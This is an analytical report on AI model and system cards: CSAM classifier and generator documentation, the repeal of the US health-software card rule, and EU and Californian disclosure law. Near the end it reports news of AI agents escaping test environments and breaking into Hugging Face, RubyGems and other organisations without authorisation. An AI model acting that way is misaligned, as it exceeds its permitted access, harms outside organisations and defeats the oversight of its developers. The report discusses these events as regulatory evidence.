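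Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards, plus supporting pages, to try to condense frontier models' documentation into something the size of a Pokémon card. The documents total about 476,000 words, or about 32 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. They found the cards hard to compare. Some developers report dozens of measured results and others only a few. Companies that report scores on the same benchmark may give their models different tools, different subsets of the tasks or different amounts of time to reason.

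### Image and video generators

Documentation is thinner for models that make pictures and video. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a machine-learning conference in July 2026, focuses on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which offenders increasingly make with AI. It checks whether 14 generators on popular leaderboards have public cards, and whether those cards report any evaluation concerning children, sexually explicit content in general, or CSAM.

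| What the developer had published | Generators |
|---|---|
| A card covering all three topics | Sora, Sora 2 |
| A card covering explicit content only | DALL·E 3 |
| A card covering none of the three | Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image |
| No card | Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika, Luma |

So five of the 14 had no card, and only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models addressed child safety. Companies can be inconsistent between products. xAI did well in the Atlas but had no card for its image generator. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro came with a separate safety report, but its cards for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 covered none of the three topics.

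Kale and colleagues warn that missing documentation doesn't mean missing safeguards. Runway's video generator, for example, had no card, but the company says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it checks everything users upload against databases of known abuse images, runs a classifier to catch new ones, and permanently bans offenders. This description alone isn't evidence that the safeguards work.

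Some of the gaps also have a legal cause. In the United States it is illegal to prompt a model for CSAM, even as a test, so developers have no lawful way to directly measure how often a model produces such images. They either test related content that is legal to produce or avoid the subject.

Kale and colleagues are ambivalent about cards as a remedy. They think filling one in makes a developer stop and consider the safeguards, but point out that a developer can report having none and release the model anyway. They also worry that offenders could read cards to find the most vulnerable generators. That risk seems real for models that anyone can download, because an offender can pick the one with the weakest protection. A statement such as "we removed adult content from the training data" is less of a worry because it gives an offender little to exploit.

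### Seven years without a card

Classifiers that detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are a more unusual case of missing cards, because most of the people who need the information are trying to protect children. Platforms find known images by hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of already verified images. A new image has no fingerprint on file, so platforms also use classifiers that estimate how likely it is to show abuse.

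In April 2026, François, Mitchell and colleagues complained in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that the child safety field had no standard documentation at all. Margaret Mitchell was also the first author of the original model card paper, published more than seven years earlier. They argued that cards had become normal elsewhere, on Hugging Face and at the large AI developers, and that EU law was beginning to require something similar. They did not cite a broken promise by any particular company.

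Without cards, a safety engineer choosing a detection tool typically couldn't find out which of two methods it used, according to François and colleagues. Some vendors train a classifier on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age, which avoids handling illegal material but can miss an image in which the child's face is hidden. François and colleagues add that, in their experience, organisations routinely give up on such tools because they can't evaluate them.

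They attribute the lack of published error rates to the market. Fewer than five classifiers for new material are commercially available, and two of them, Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API, make up most of the outside tools that platforms report using. With few rivals and high switching costs, a vendor gains little by publishing its error rates. It may also fear publishing first, since an imperfect score looks bad when nobody else has published one.

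François and colleagues anticipate the objection that a card would help offenders evade detection. They answer that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should use several layers of protection so that if one fails, others still work. This is the usual view in computer security, but it is more convincing for broad error rates, which are little help to an offender trying to get a particular image through, than for a precise description of what the classifier misses.

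### OpenAI's classifier card

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new CSAM image classifier, which it offers free to approved organisations. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card is the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST, whose president is François, makes free software for online safety teams and was a launch partner, so it has an interest in praising the card.

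OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of such images. The card reports results for photographs and AI-generated images, broken down by estimated age, race and sex. ROOST notes that OpenAI acknowledges weaker results for the youngest children and some demographic groups, and that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video.

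Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), including Mitchell and François, quote the most troubling result in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The main signal missed about 38.7 percent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 9.7 to 15.5 percent for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, an abuse image of a Black child was about two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected by that signal.

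This is the kind of disaggregated result recommended in the 2019 proposal, and the long system cards mostly lack it. A presence score would not reflect the figure itself, since an auditor would tick "results by race" whether it was 61 percent or 91 percent.

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that platforms can use these measurements to set the cut-off for flagging an image and decide when to bring in human reviewers, and that OpenAI and other developers can use them to decide what to fix. They also think other classifiers probably have similar biases, but nobody can check because no other vendor has published a card. As with Perspective API, the company that published the most also has the best-documented faults.

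Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) also gives OpenAI's estimates for images that users upload. The classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse, which is consistent with finding the same number of cases among 52 percent as many flags (1/0.52 ≈ 1.9).

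### Precision when the target is rare

Precision is the share of flagged images that really show abuse, or one minus the false discovery rate. ROOST credits OpenAI with explaining why precision on a prepared test set can be very different from precision on real traffic. As in the screening example, the false discovery rate rises when the target is rare, and abuse images may be far more common in a test set than among ordinary uploads.

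Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier catches 90 percent of abuse images and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless ones. If *p* is the share of all images that show abuse, then:

precision = 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.005(1 − *p*))

For a million images, this gives:

| Share showing abuse | Abuse images caught | Harmless images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a balanced test set) | 450,000 | 2,500 | 99.4% |
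| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 4,950 | 64.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows. But a platform that saw only the 99.4 percent figure might automatically suspend every flagged account, and on the traffic in the last row, about 98 of every 100 flags would be false. Reviewers would have to check about 5,090 images to find 90 real cases.

The platform could raise the cut-off instead. Suppose that at a stricter setting the classifier catches 70 percent of abuse images and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of harmless ones. Reviewers would then see about 170 images, 70 of them actual abuse images, so precision would rise to 41 percent, but the classifier would miss 20 more abuse images. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on how many reviewers the platform has, and the platform cannot work this out if the vendor publishes only a single accuracy figure.

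Newsroom America lists results from three early users, which need the same care. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. This precision would probably be lower on a platform where such images are rarer. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a share that depends partly on the company's rules for banning people. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, but this detection rate doesn't show how many harmless drawings it flagged. None of these figures can be ranked against the others, or against figures for Thorn's or Google's classifier.

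Comparing vendors would require running all the classifiers on the same images. François and colleagues suggest that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a secure test set. Developers would submit their models without seeing the images, and the body would return the results in a standard form for the card. OpenAI's card also calls for shared, independent testing. ROOST has begun research on the accuracy of these tools, led by Rebecca Portnoff, a co-author of the review of 14 generators. That review lists Portnoff's affiliation as Thorn, which makes one of the classifiers such a test would have to include.

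## US health software: model cards required, then dropped

Developers wrote most of the cards described so far voluntarily, but the US government required something very close to a model card for the AI tools in hospital record software. The requirement took effect at the start of 2025, and the government has since repealed it, effective December 28, 2026.

### What HTI-1 required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes, so developers have a strong reason to have their software certified. ONC reported in the Federal Register that 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians had a certified system in 2021.

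ONC extended the programme to AI with the HTI-1 rule, which it proposed in April 2023 and finalised that December. According to *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, a peer-reviewed article on health law, the rule covered technology that derives relationships from training data and produces an output such as a prediction or recommendation. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI* gives the example of a tool that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It adds that the rule would probably also cover large language models if the developer supplied them to support decisions.

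Under HTI-1, developers had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the facts had to be in plain language, and that the software could show them directly or behind a link. Users also had to be able to edit the entries, so a hospital could add its own test results.

ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) sets out the regulation, which sorts the 31 attributes into nine groups. The last column shows what a developer might have disclosed about an imaginary sepsis alert.

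| Group | Attributes | Imaginary sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Vendor's name and contact details; vendor paid for development; predicts sepsis within six hours as a score from 0 to 100 |
| Purpose | 4 | For nurses and doctors treating adults on general wards; prompts a check of the patient and does not order treatment |
| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Not for children or maternity wards; known to miss cases soon after surgery |
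| Development and inputs | 4 | Trained on adult stays at three city teaching hospitals; uses age and sex; few rural patients in the data |
| Fairness process | 2 | Developer compared missed cases by race and sex, then adjusted the model |
| External validation | 4 | A university tested it at one other hospital, with a description of the patients and method |
| Measured performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on data from the training hospitals and from elsewhere; any studies of its effect on deaths |
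| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | Accuracy and fairness checked every three months; results on the buyer's own patients |
| Updates | 2 | Retrained once a year; how often the developer corrects problems |

The performance entries could have changed a purchase. Suppose the imaginary alert caught 80 percent of sepsis cases at the training hospitals, and 30 percent of its alerts were correct. At the outside hospital it caught 60 percent of cases, and 15 percent of its alerts were correct. A buyer with 500 sepsis cases a year could work out what to expect:

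| | If results match the training hospitals | If results match the outside hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 400 | 300 |
| Cases missed | 100 | 200 |
| Total alerts | 1,333 | 2,000 |
| False alerts | 933 | 1,700 |

A hospital that saw only the first set of results would plan for two or three false alerts a day. If its patients were more like those at the outside hospital, it would get nearly five a day and miss twice as many cases. This comparison tests robustness, although the regulation calls it external validation. The fairness entries would let a hospital do the same calculation for separate groups of patients.

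But HTI-1 required developers only to disclose tests and did not require them to run any. If a developer had no results from outside hospitals, no results on the buyer's own patients, or no studies of health outcomes, it could mark those entries as unavailable. A buyer can still learn something from a visible gap, but a tool could meet the requirement with several of the most useful entries empty.

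The "purpose" group also touched on human control, which the 2019 template leaves out, by requiring developers to state whether a tool was meant to inform, augment or replace a clinician's decision. None of the 31 entries covered how a clinician should override a bad alert. However, certified software had to let "a limited set of identified users" choose which tools to switch on, so someone at the hospital controlled whether the alert ran.

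HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of each tool. They had to analyse eight characteristics, including robustness, safety and fairness, and take steps to reduce the risks they found. They also had to have policies for how they acquired and used data. In principle, this was more demanding than the model card requirement, because a developer can fill in a model card without changing the product.

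Both duties covered only tools that the record software's developer supplied. ONC interpreted this to include another company's tool if the developer explicitly offered it to customers. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a guide for academic medical centres, says hospitals must also document models they build themselves. That seems too broad, since HTI-1 set conditions for certifying software and did not regulate hospitals directly.

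### The repeal

ONC proposed removing both duties in December 2025 as part of HTI-5, a much larger deregulatory rule. By then, hospitals had had access to the attributes for about a year.

The change of administration was one reason for the repeal. HTI-1 had cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A new order then required agencies to review their actions under Biden's AI order. But ONC pointed out that it had first proposed the attributes more than six months before Biden issued that order, and its reasons for repeal are mostly practical.

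ONC's main argument was that the attributes were not being used. Developers had told ONC that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with them during care. ONC added that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed or modified one, or that the attributes had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable when choosing a tool.

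ONC also withdrew its earlier forecast of the benefits. In HTI-1, it had estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. In the HTI-5 proposal, it wrote that these benefits "are not being realized".

Developers of health record software also complained that the requirements were unfair because other technology companies selling similar health AI did not have to meet them. In a letter that ONC quotes, the developers' trade association called this "simply unacceptable". ONC agreed with the developers that the limits of its legal authority prevented it from treating similar products alike, and that the requirements held back innovation.

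HHS released the final rule on October 26, 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification*, reports that ONC had scaled the plan back significantly. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria, but Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, counts only 14 removals and seven revisions in the final version. ONC kept the model card repeal in full. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the deleted paragraphs, which cover the source attributes, access to them, and risk management.

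The deletion also removes requirements that predate HTI-1. HIMSS lists four, which ONC already applied to older decision support tools: a citation for the evidence, the developer, the funding source and the release date.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a blog about AI in medicine, summarises ONC's final reasons for dropping the requirement. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. According to the essay, a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy AI tools and oversee their safety. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but went ahead with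 the removal.

An agency may reasonably follow a minority of commenters if their arguments are better. The EHR Association (2026), the developers' trade association, welcomed the final rule in general terms but did not mention model cards. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists the rule's effective date as December 28, 2026, so the old duties formally apply until then.

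### Did anyone open the cards?

ONC said only that it had no *public* evidence that anyone had opened an attribute, but hospitals and their software vendors had little reason to publish such evidence. If a nurse opened the sepsis alert's card, the only record would probably be in a private log.

Those logs can be made public. The same HTI-5 proposal cites usage reports from three large developers to show that hospitals used a different function, which combines a patient's records from several sources. Customers of one developer, Epic, had used it to reconcile 66 million medications. ONC could have asked for similar counts of how often users in each job opened the attributes. Those counts would have been far better evidence than the developers' general account of what clinicians have time for, especially since the developers wanted the requirement removed.

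A count of openings would also need careful interpretation. A purchasing committee might read a card once and reject the tool. The log would show one view, even though the card had affected every patient who would otherwise have been screened with the tool. A card that nurses opened a thousand times would look much more successful, even if it had changed nothing.

Evidence that hospitals did use the attributes is no stronger. *Appendix C* lists them as required on its checklist for new clinical AI tools, and reports that several major academic medical centres adopted model cards for their own models because of HTI-1. This suggests that the committees had a use for them. But the guide gives no figures, and academic centres are the hospitals most likely to have staff who can interpret a validation study.

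AHIMA, an association of health information professionals, writes in *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* that organisations were meant to use the attributes to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. Finding out whether hospitals did so would take interviews with their committees or a review of their purchasing records.

In *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, a peer-reviewed study of a surgical risk calculator, clinicians stressed the importance of clearly documenting how a tool was derived and validated. One wanted to see "what population studies have been done for it". HTI-1's entries on training data and external validation would have supplied this information. But people often ask for information they later ignore, and the study did not observe anyone using HTI-1's attributes.

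ONC's evidence therefore supports some of its conclusions better than others. It is plausible that clinicians rarely read the cards at the bedside, given how little time they have. The analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study struggled with a standard card even with a researcher beside them and no patients waiting. It is unknown whether hospital committees read the cards. ONC's strongest conclusion, that the information was not valuable to hospitals, had the least evidence behind it. Testing it would require giving some committees the attributes and others only the vendor's sales material, then comparing the tools they chose.

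For the sepsis forecast to come true, a hospital would have to read the attributes, replace its current alert with a better one, train its staff, and then treat enough patients for the savings to show. Hospitals had been able to start only about a year before ONC proposed the repeal, so the absence of a published benefit by then is weak evidence about the ten-year total. But the $3 billion was a projection, so the original case for the requirement was not based on measured benefits either.

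### Costs and benefits

HHS puts the value of HTI-5's savings at $1.55 billion. Pennic gives the basis for this figure, a net saving of $108.1 million a year from 2027, continuing forever and discounted at 7 percent a year. A permanent annual saving is worth the yearly amount divided by the discount rate:

$108.1 million / 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion

This figure is the saving from the whole rule, including the deletion of 14 criteria that have nothing to do with AI model cards. Citing it as the cost of the cards overstates that cost, perhaps by a lot.

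Another part of the proposal, which simplifies how software records patient demographics, shows most clearly how ONC estimates the savings from revising a criterion. ONC had earlier estimated that developers would need 720 to 1,860 hours per product to build the required functions. It assumed that the revision would save 5 percent of that effort each year, or 36 to 93 hours per product. For 352 products at $139 an hour, the yearly saving is about $1.8 million to $4.6 million.

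The result depends heavily on the 5 percent figure, which is a judgement. ONC says it developed its own general method for estimating maintenance costs because it was "not aware of any published evidence" to inform the calculation directly. That is normal when nobody has measured the costs. But ONC treated the lack of published evidence on the cards' benefits as a reason to repeal them, even though it estimated their costs without such evidence.

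HTI-5 as a whole would save about $1.1 billion over ten years, without discounting. By a rough comparison, the attributes would have been worth that much if they had delivered 36 percent of the benefit in the most optimistic sepsis forecast. The evidence does not rule this out, but it also does not rule out that nobody acted on the attributes, in which case they were worth nothing.

The argument for repeal is still serious. Developers faced certain, recurring costs, and after more than a year and a half, supporters of the cards had good reasons to expect benefits but little evidence of them. It is reasonable to expect a government that imposes paperwork to show some benefit. (A later section takes up the general argument that mandatory disclosure rarely works.) Uneven coverage further weakened the case for the cards, since a hospital could buy a similar sepsis alert without a card from an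 uncertified company. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also argues that lower barriers to entry will increase competition and give hospitals more choice of software.

Much of this would also support a smaller rule that kept only the entries on known limitations, outside validation and performance by group. ONC took this approach with another part of the same criterion, which required certified software to support predictive tools that used any item on a long list of standard patient data, including phone number type. It proposed to narrow the list to the kinds of data that such tools were likely to need.

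### What hospitals have to do now

Hospitals can still ask vendors for the same information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A contract could improve on HTI-1, because a hospital could insist on a test with its own patients and refuse "not available" as an answer.

A large hospital group can probably get such terms. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody who knows which questions to ask. It is also where a model trained in city teaching hospitals is most likely to perform poorly. Separate contracts also duplicate work. Under HTI-1, a developer had to document its validation results once for all its customers. Now each hospital has to request them, possibly in a different format, and compare vendors without a common list.

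Four months before the repeal, HHS leaders said the health sector had asked the department for support with AI governance and with evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). This suggests that many hospitals find governing and evaluating AI tools difficult, though it does not show that they wanted HTI-1's particular list.

ONC points out that the FDA is responsible for the safety of algorithms. But Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal minimum for them. That rule would not help a hospital whose sepsis alert misses cases equally often in every group.

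Nonalgorithmic also draws a lesson from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and human review raised the total to 84 percent. Reviewers therefore approved 58 percent of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). This is not an error rate, because the AI may have been right to pass some of those requests to a person, but it shows how much the outcomes depended on the reviewers.

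The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, which the essay presents as the kind of fact the labels were meant to reveal. A card written before the pilot could have disclosed this pay arrangement, but not how often people would overrule the AI. Those figures came from the government's records of actual decisions, so they support monitoring more than labels. HTI-5's removal of the risk management duty may therefore matter more to patients than its removal of the attributes, because no federal rule now requires the developer to keep checking how a predictive tool performs after a hospital installs it.

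The cards may not disappear immediately, because developers have already written them and built the screens that display them. When ONC proposed to drop its requirement for a list of patients' implanted devices, it predicted that developers would keep the function because removing it would be costly and against their customers' interests. The same could happen with model cards, at least for existing tools. If many hospitals demand the attributes in their contracts during 2027, that will be the first good evidence that people were reading them. If they don't, ONC will look closer to right, although some hospitals may not ask because they have no leverage over their vendors. Any cards that remain could become inaccurate as developers retrain the models, as happened with Perspective API.

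## European and Californian law: documentation for regulators, customers and the public

While the US health department was dropping its model card rule, the European Union and California were introducing documentation duties for developers of general-purpose models. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

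The two laws differ most in who can read the documents. In the EU, developers give the detailed safety information to a regulator, which has to keep it confidential, while in California they publish a much shorter account on their websites.

### The EU's AI Act

The main documentation rule is Article 53, which covers developers of general-purpose models. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must:

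- write technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations, and give this to regulators on request
- give documentation to downstream developers, who build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Only the training summary has to be public. The regulators are the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities in each member state.

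Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documentation. The first part of the regulators' list, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, applies to every model and covers items such as its intended tasks, architecture, training data and energy consumption. The second part applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Chae and colleagues give the threshold for this category as 10²⁵ computing operations during training. Developers of these models must add evaluation results, the criteria and metrics behind them, their method for identifying limitations, and a description of any red teaming.

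Downstream developers are entitled to much less. The list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the licence, the maximum input size and the origin of the training data, but not test results, safeguards or known failures. Article 53 partly makes up for this by requiring the documentation to give downstream developers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The model's developer largely decides how much detail that takes, and may also protect trade secrets.

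Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, the developer must use a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model, and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. Models with systemic risk can't qualify.

The exemption makes sense for facts that anyone can read from the published files, but less sense for limitations, which nobody can find without testing the model. Most cards on Hugging Face contain little about them. Because of the exemption, a small company that builds on a mid-sized open model has no right under Article 53 to be told where the model fails, whereas a customer of a similar closed model does.

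### The Model Documentation Form

Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to demonstrate compliance in some other adequate way. The code's transparency chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form*, which marks the intended readers of each entry. A selection shows the pattern:

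| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of product the model suits or doesn't suit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | As a range | As a range |
| Computing used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
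| Checks for unsuitable training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures against bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |

Developers must offer the information in the last column to downstream developers unprompted. The AI Office must request the entries meant for it, explain why it wants them, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office.

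The form has no entry for known limitations, test results, robustness or human oversight. The entries on uses and products come closest, but they let a developer describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, whereas the 2019 template included both. A developer could therefore write "translation, customer support and programming" without mentioning that the model is unsuitable for medical diagnosis.

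Downstream developers can ask for any further information they need to understand the relevant limitations. Signatories must supply it, normally within 14 days, according to the part of the code reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. This right is more useful to a company that already suspects a problem than to one that doesn't know what to ask.

Signatories must also update the form when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years. Such a record would have helped users of Perspective API, who couldn't tell what had changed. However, the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing this information.

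### The safety and security report

Signatories with the most capable models also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs* lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of such models when the code was published.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full version up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately send an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. The company can't redact anything unless national security law requires it to.

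This report should be more informative than a public system card in several ways. The company has to explain why the risks are acceptable, with details of its safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Mowshowitz wanted to know nearly the same things about Anthropic's decision on biological weapons. The company must also describe the limitations of each safeguard and how much access it gave outside evaluators.

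Evaluation results come with the methods and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection stops a company from picking flattering examples, but five is a small number. If a model misbehaves in 2 percent of transcripts, the chance that five random ones include a failure is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

With 100 samples, the chance would be about 87 percent. The five samples are therefore more useful for understanding what a test involved than for checking its result. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

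Companies must update the report when something seriously undermines their case for release, such as a serious incident or a near miss. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

The public gets summaries of these reports only "as necessary". A company may refer the AI Office to a system card for some of a report's contents, but someone who reads only the card can't tell what else the AI Office received.

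### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU threshold for systemic risk, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. A common rule of thumb shows what this means in practice:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

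Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the EU threshold but well under California's. Training one with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over both.

A developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. This covers roughly the same information as the first two sections of a 2019 model card, without the version history or the training method.

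Large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have to add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results
- how far outside evaluators took part
- other steps they took under their safety framework, which they must also publish

Developers can put all of this in a system card or model card, so companies that already published long cards had little to change.

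SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, so it addresses controllability, but only in extreme cases. An AI tool that gives thousands of patients slightly worse advice doesn't meet the definition.

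Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, which is an improvement on a card that omits information without saying so.

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and not following the company's own framework. Mitchell and colleagues left the accuracy of a model card to the integrity of its writer, but these penalties give at least some writers a legal reason to be accurate.

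The EU's maximum fines are much higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts them at 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with €2 billion in turnover, 3 percent is €60 million.

In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul and New York's legislators agreed to bring the state's RAISE Act close to California's SB 53. Under the terms they announced, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The agreement also set up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The start date was January 1, 2027, so no developer's documentation has been tested under the law yet.

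### One model under both laws

Suppose a company with €2 billion in turnover releases a model called Heron in the EU and California. Heron took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and customers use it through the company's servers. The company has signed the EU code, and its staff know five things about the model.

| Fact about Heron | AI Office | EU downstream developers | Public, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
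| It accepts at most 400,000 tokens | On request | Yes, on the form | Not required |
| It makes more medical errors in Swahili than in English | On request | Only through the general duty to explain limitations | Not required |
| Without filters, it gave dangerous biology help in 8% of attacks | Yes, with methods and samples | No specific entry | A summary of the results |
| The filters miss some requests written in code words | Yes | No specific entry | Possibly, though the company could redact it |
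| The company would reconsider the release if a certain test score doubled | Yes | No | Not required |

The AI Office can see all the documentation. People in California and Europe can read some information about the biology tests on the same public web page.

A Belgian company that wants to build a patient chatbot on Heron is worse off. The Swahili result matters most to it, but neither law's documentation requirements cover that kind of fact. The Californian report might mislead the company, because it would list Swahili as a supported language. The company's best option is to ask the developer about medical accuracy in each language.

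Small changes to the example would further reduce what has to be disclosed. If Heron came from a start-up with $100 million in revenue, SB 53 would not require the biology results. If Heron had taken 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, California would not require a report, but the EU duties would stay the same. Publishing Heron's parameters under an open licence would not reduce either set of duties, because the EU exemption for open models excludes those with systemic risk and SB 53 has no such exemption.

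### What regulators have done with the documents

The EU duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office has only been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, enforcement against models that were already on the market starts only in 2027.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two groups of requests and reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators,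 what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions. Many earlier summaries had little detail. This was the larger group, probably because anyone can see that a public document is missing, while only the AI Office can tell whether a confidential one is adequate.

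The questions about security and outside evaluators cover subjects that a Safety and Security Model Report should already address. Public accounts don't show whether the AI Office lacked reports from these companies, found their reports too vague, or just wanted more detail.

The clearest evidence that officials read company documents came in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to the retelling in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent its requests after it judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

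That suggests someone compared the documents with what the regulator needed and found them lacking. ONC could not show as much for the health model cards. But it isn't clear which documents these were. The subjects Commissioner Henna Virkkunen listed in October (security, external evaluation and monitoring) are also those of the August requests, so this may be the same inquiry.

Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the Commission admitted OpenAI had not submitted a required report on a May incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

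There seems to be no public case of the AI Office using a Model Documentation Form or a Model Report to change a release, and no fine for inadequate documentation. The AI Office has had enforcement powers for only four months, so this is weak evidence about whether the system will work. Confidentiality will make it hard to judge later too, because outsiders might never learn that the AI Office had got a company to fix a safeguard.

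*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a channel through which downstream developers can complain about inadequate documentation. Publishing the number and subjects of these complaints could give the Commission some evidence of whether anyone was trying to use the documents.

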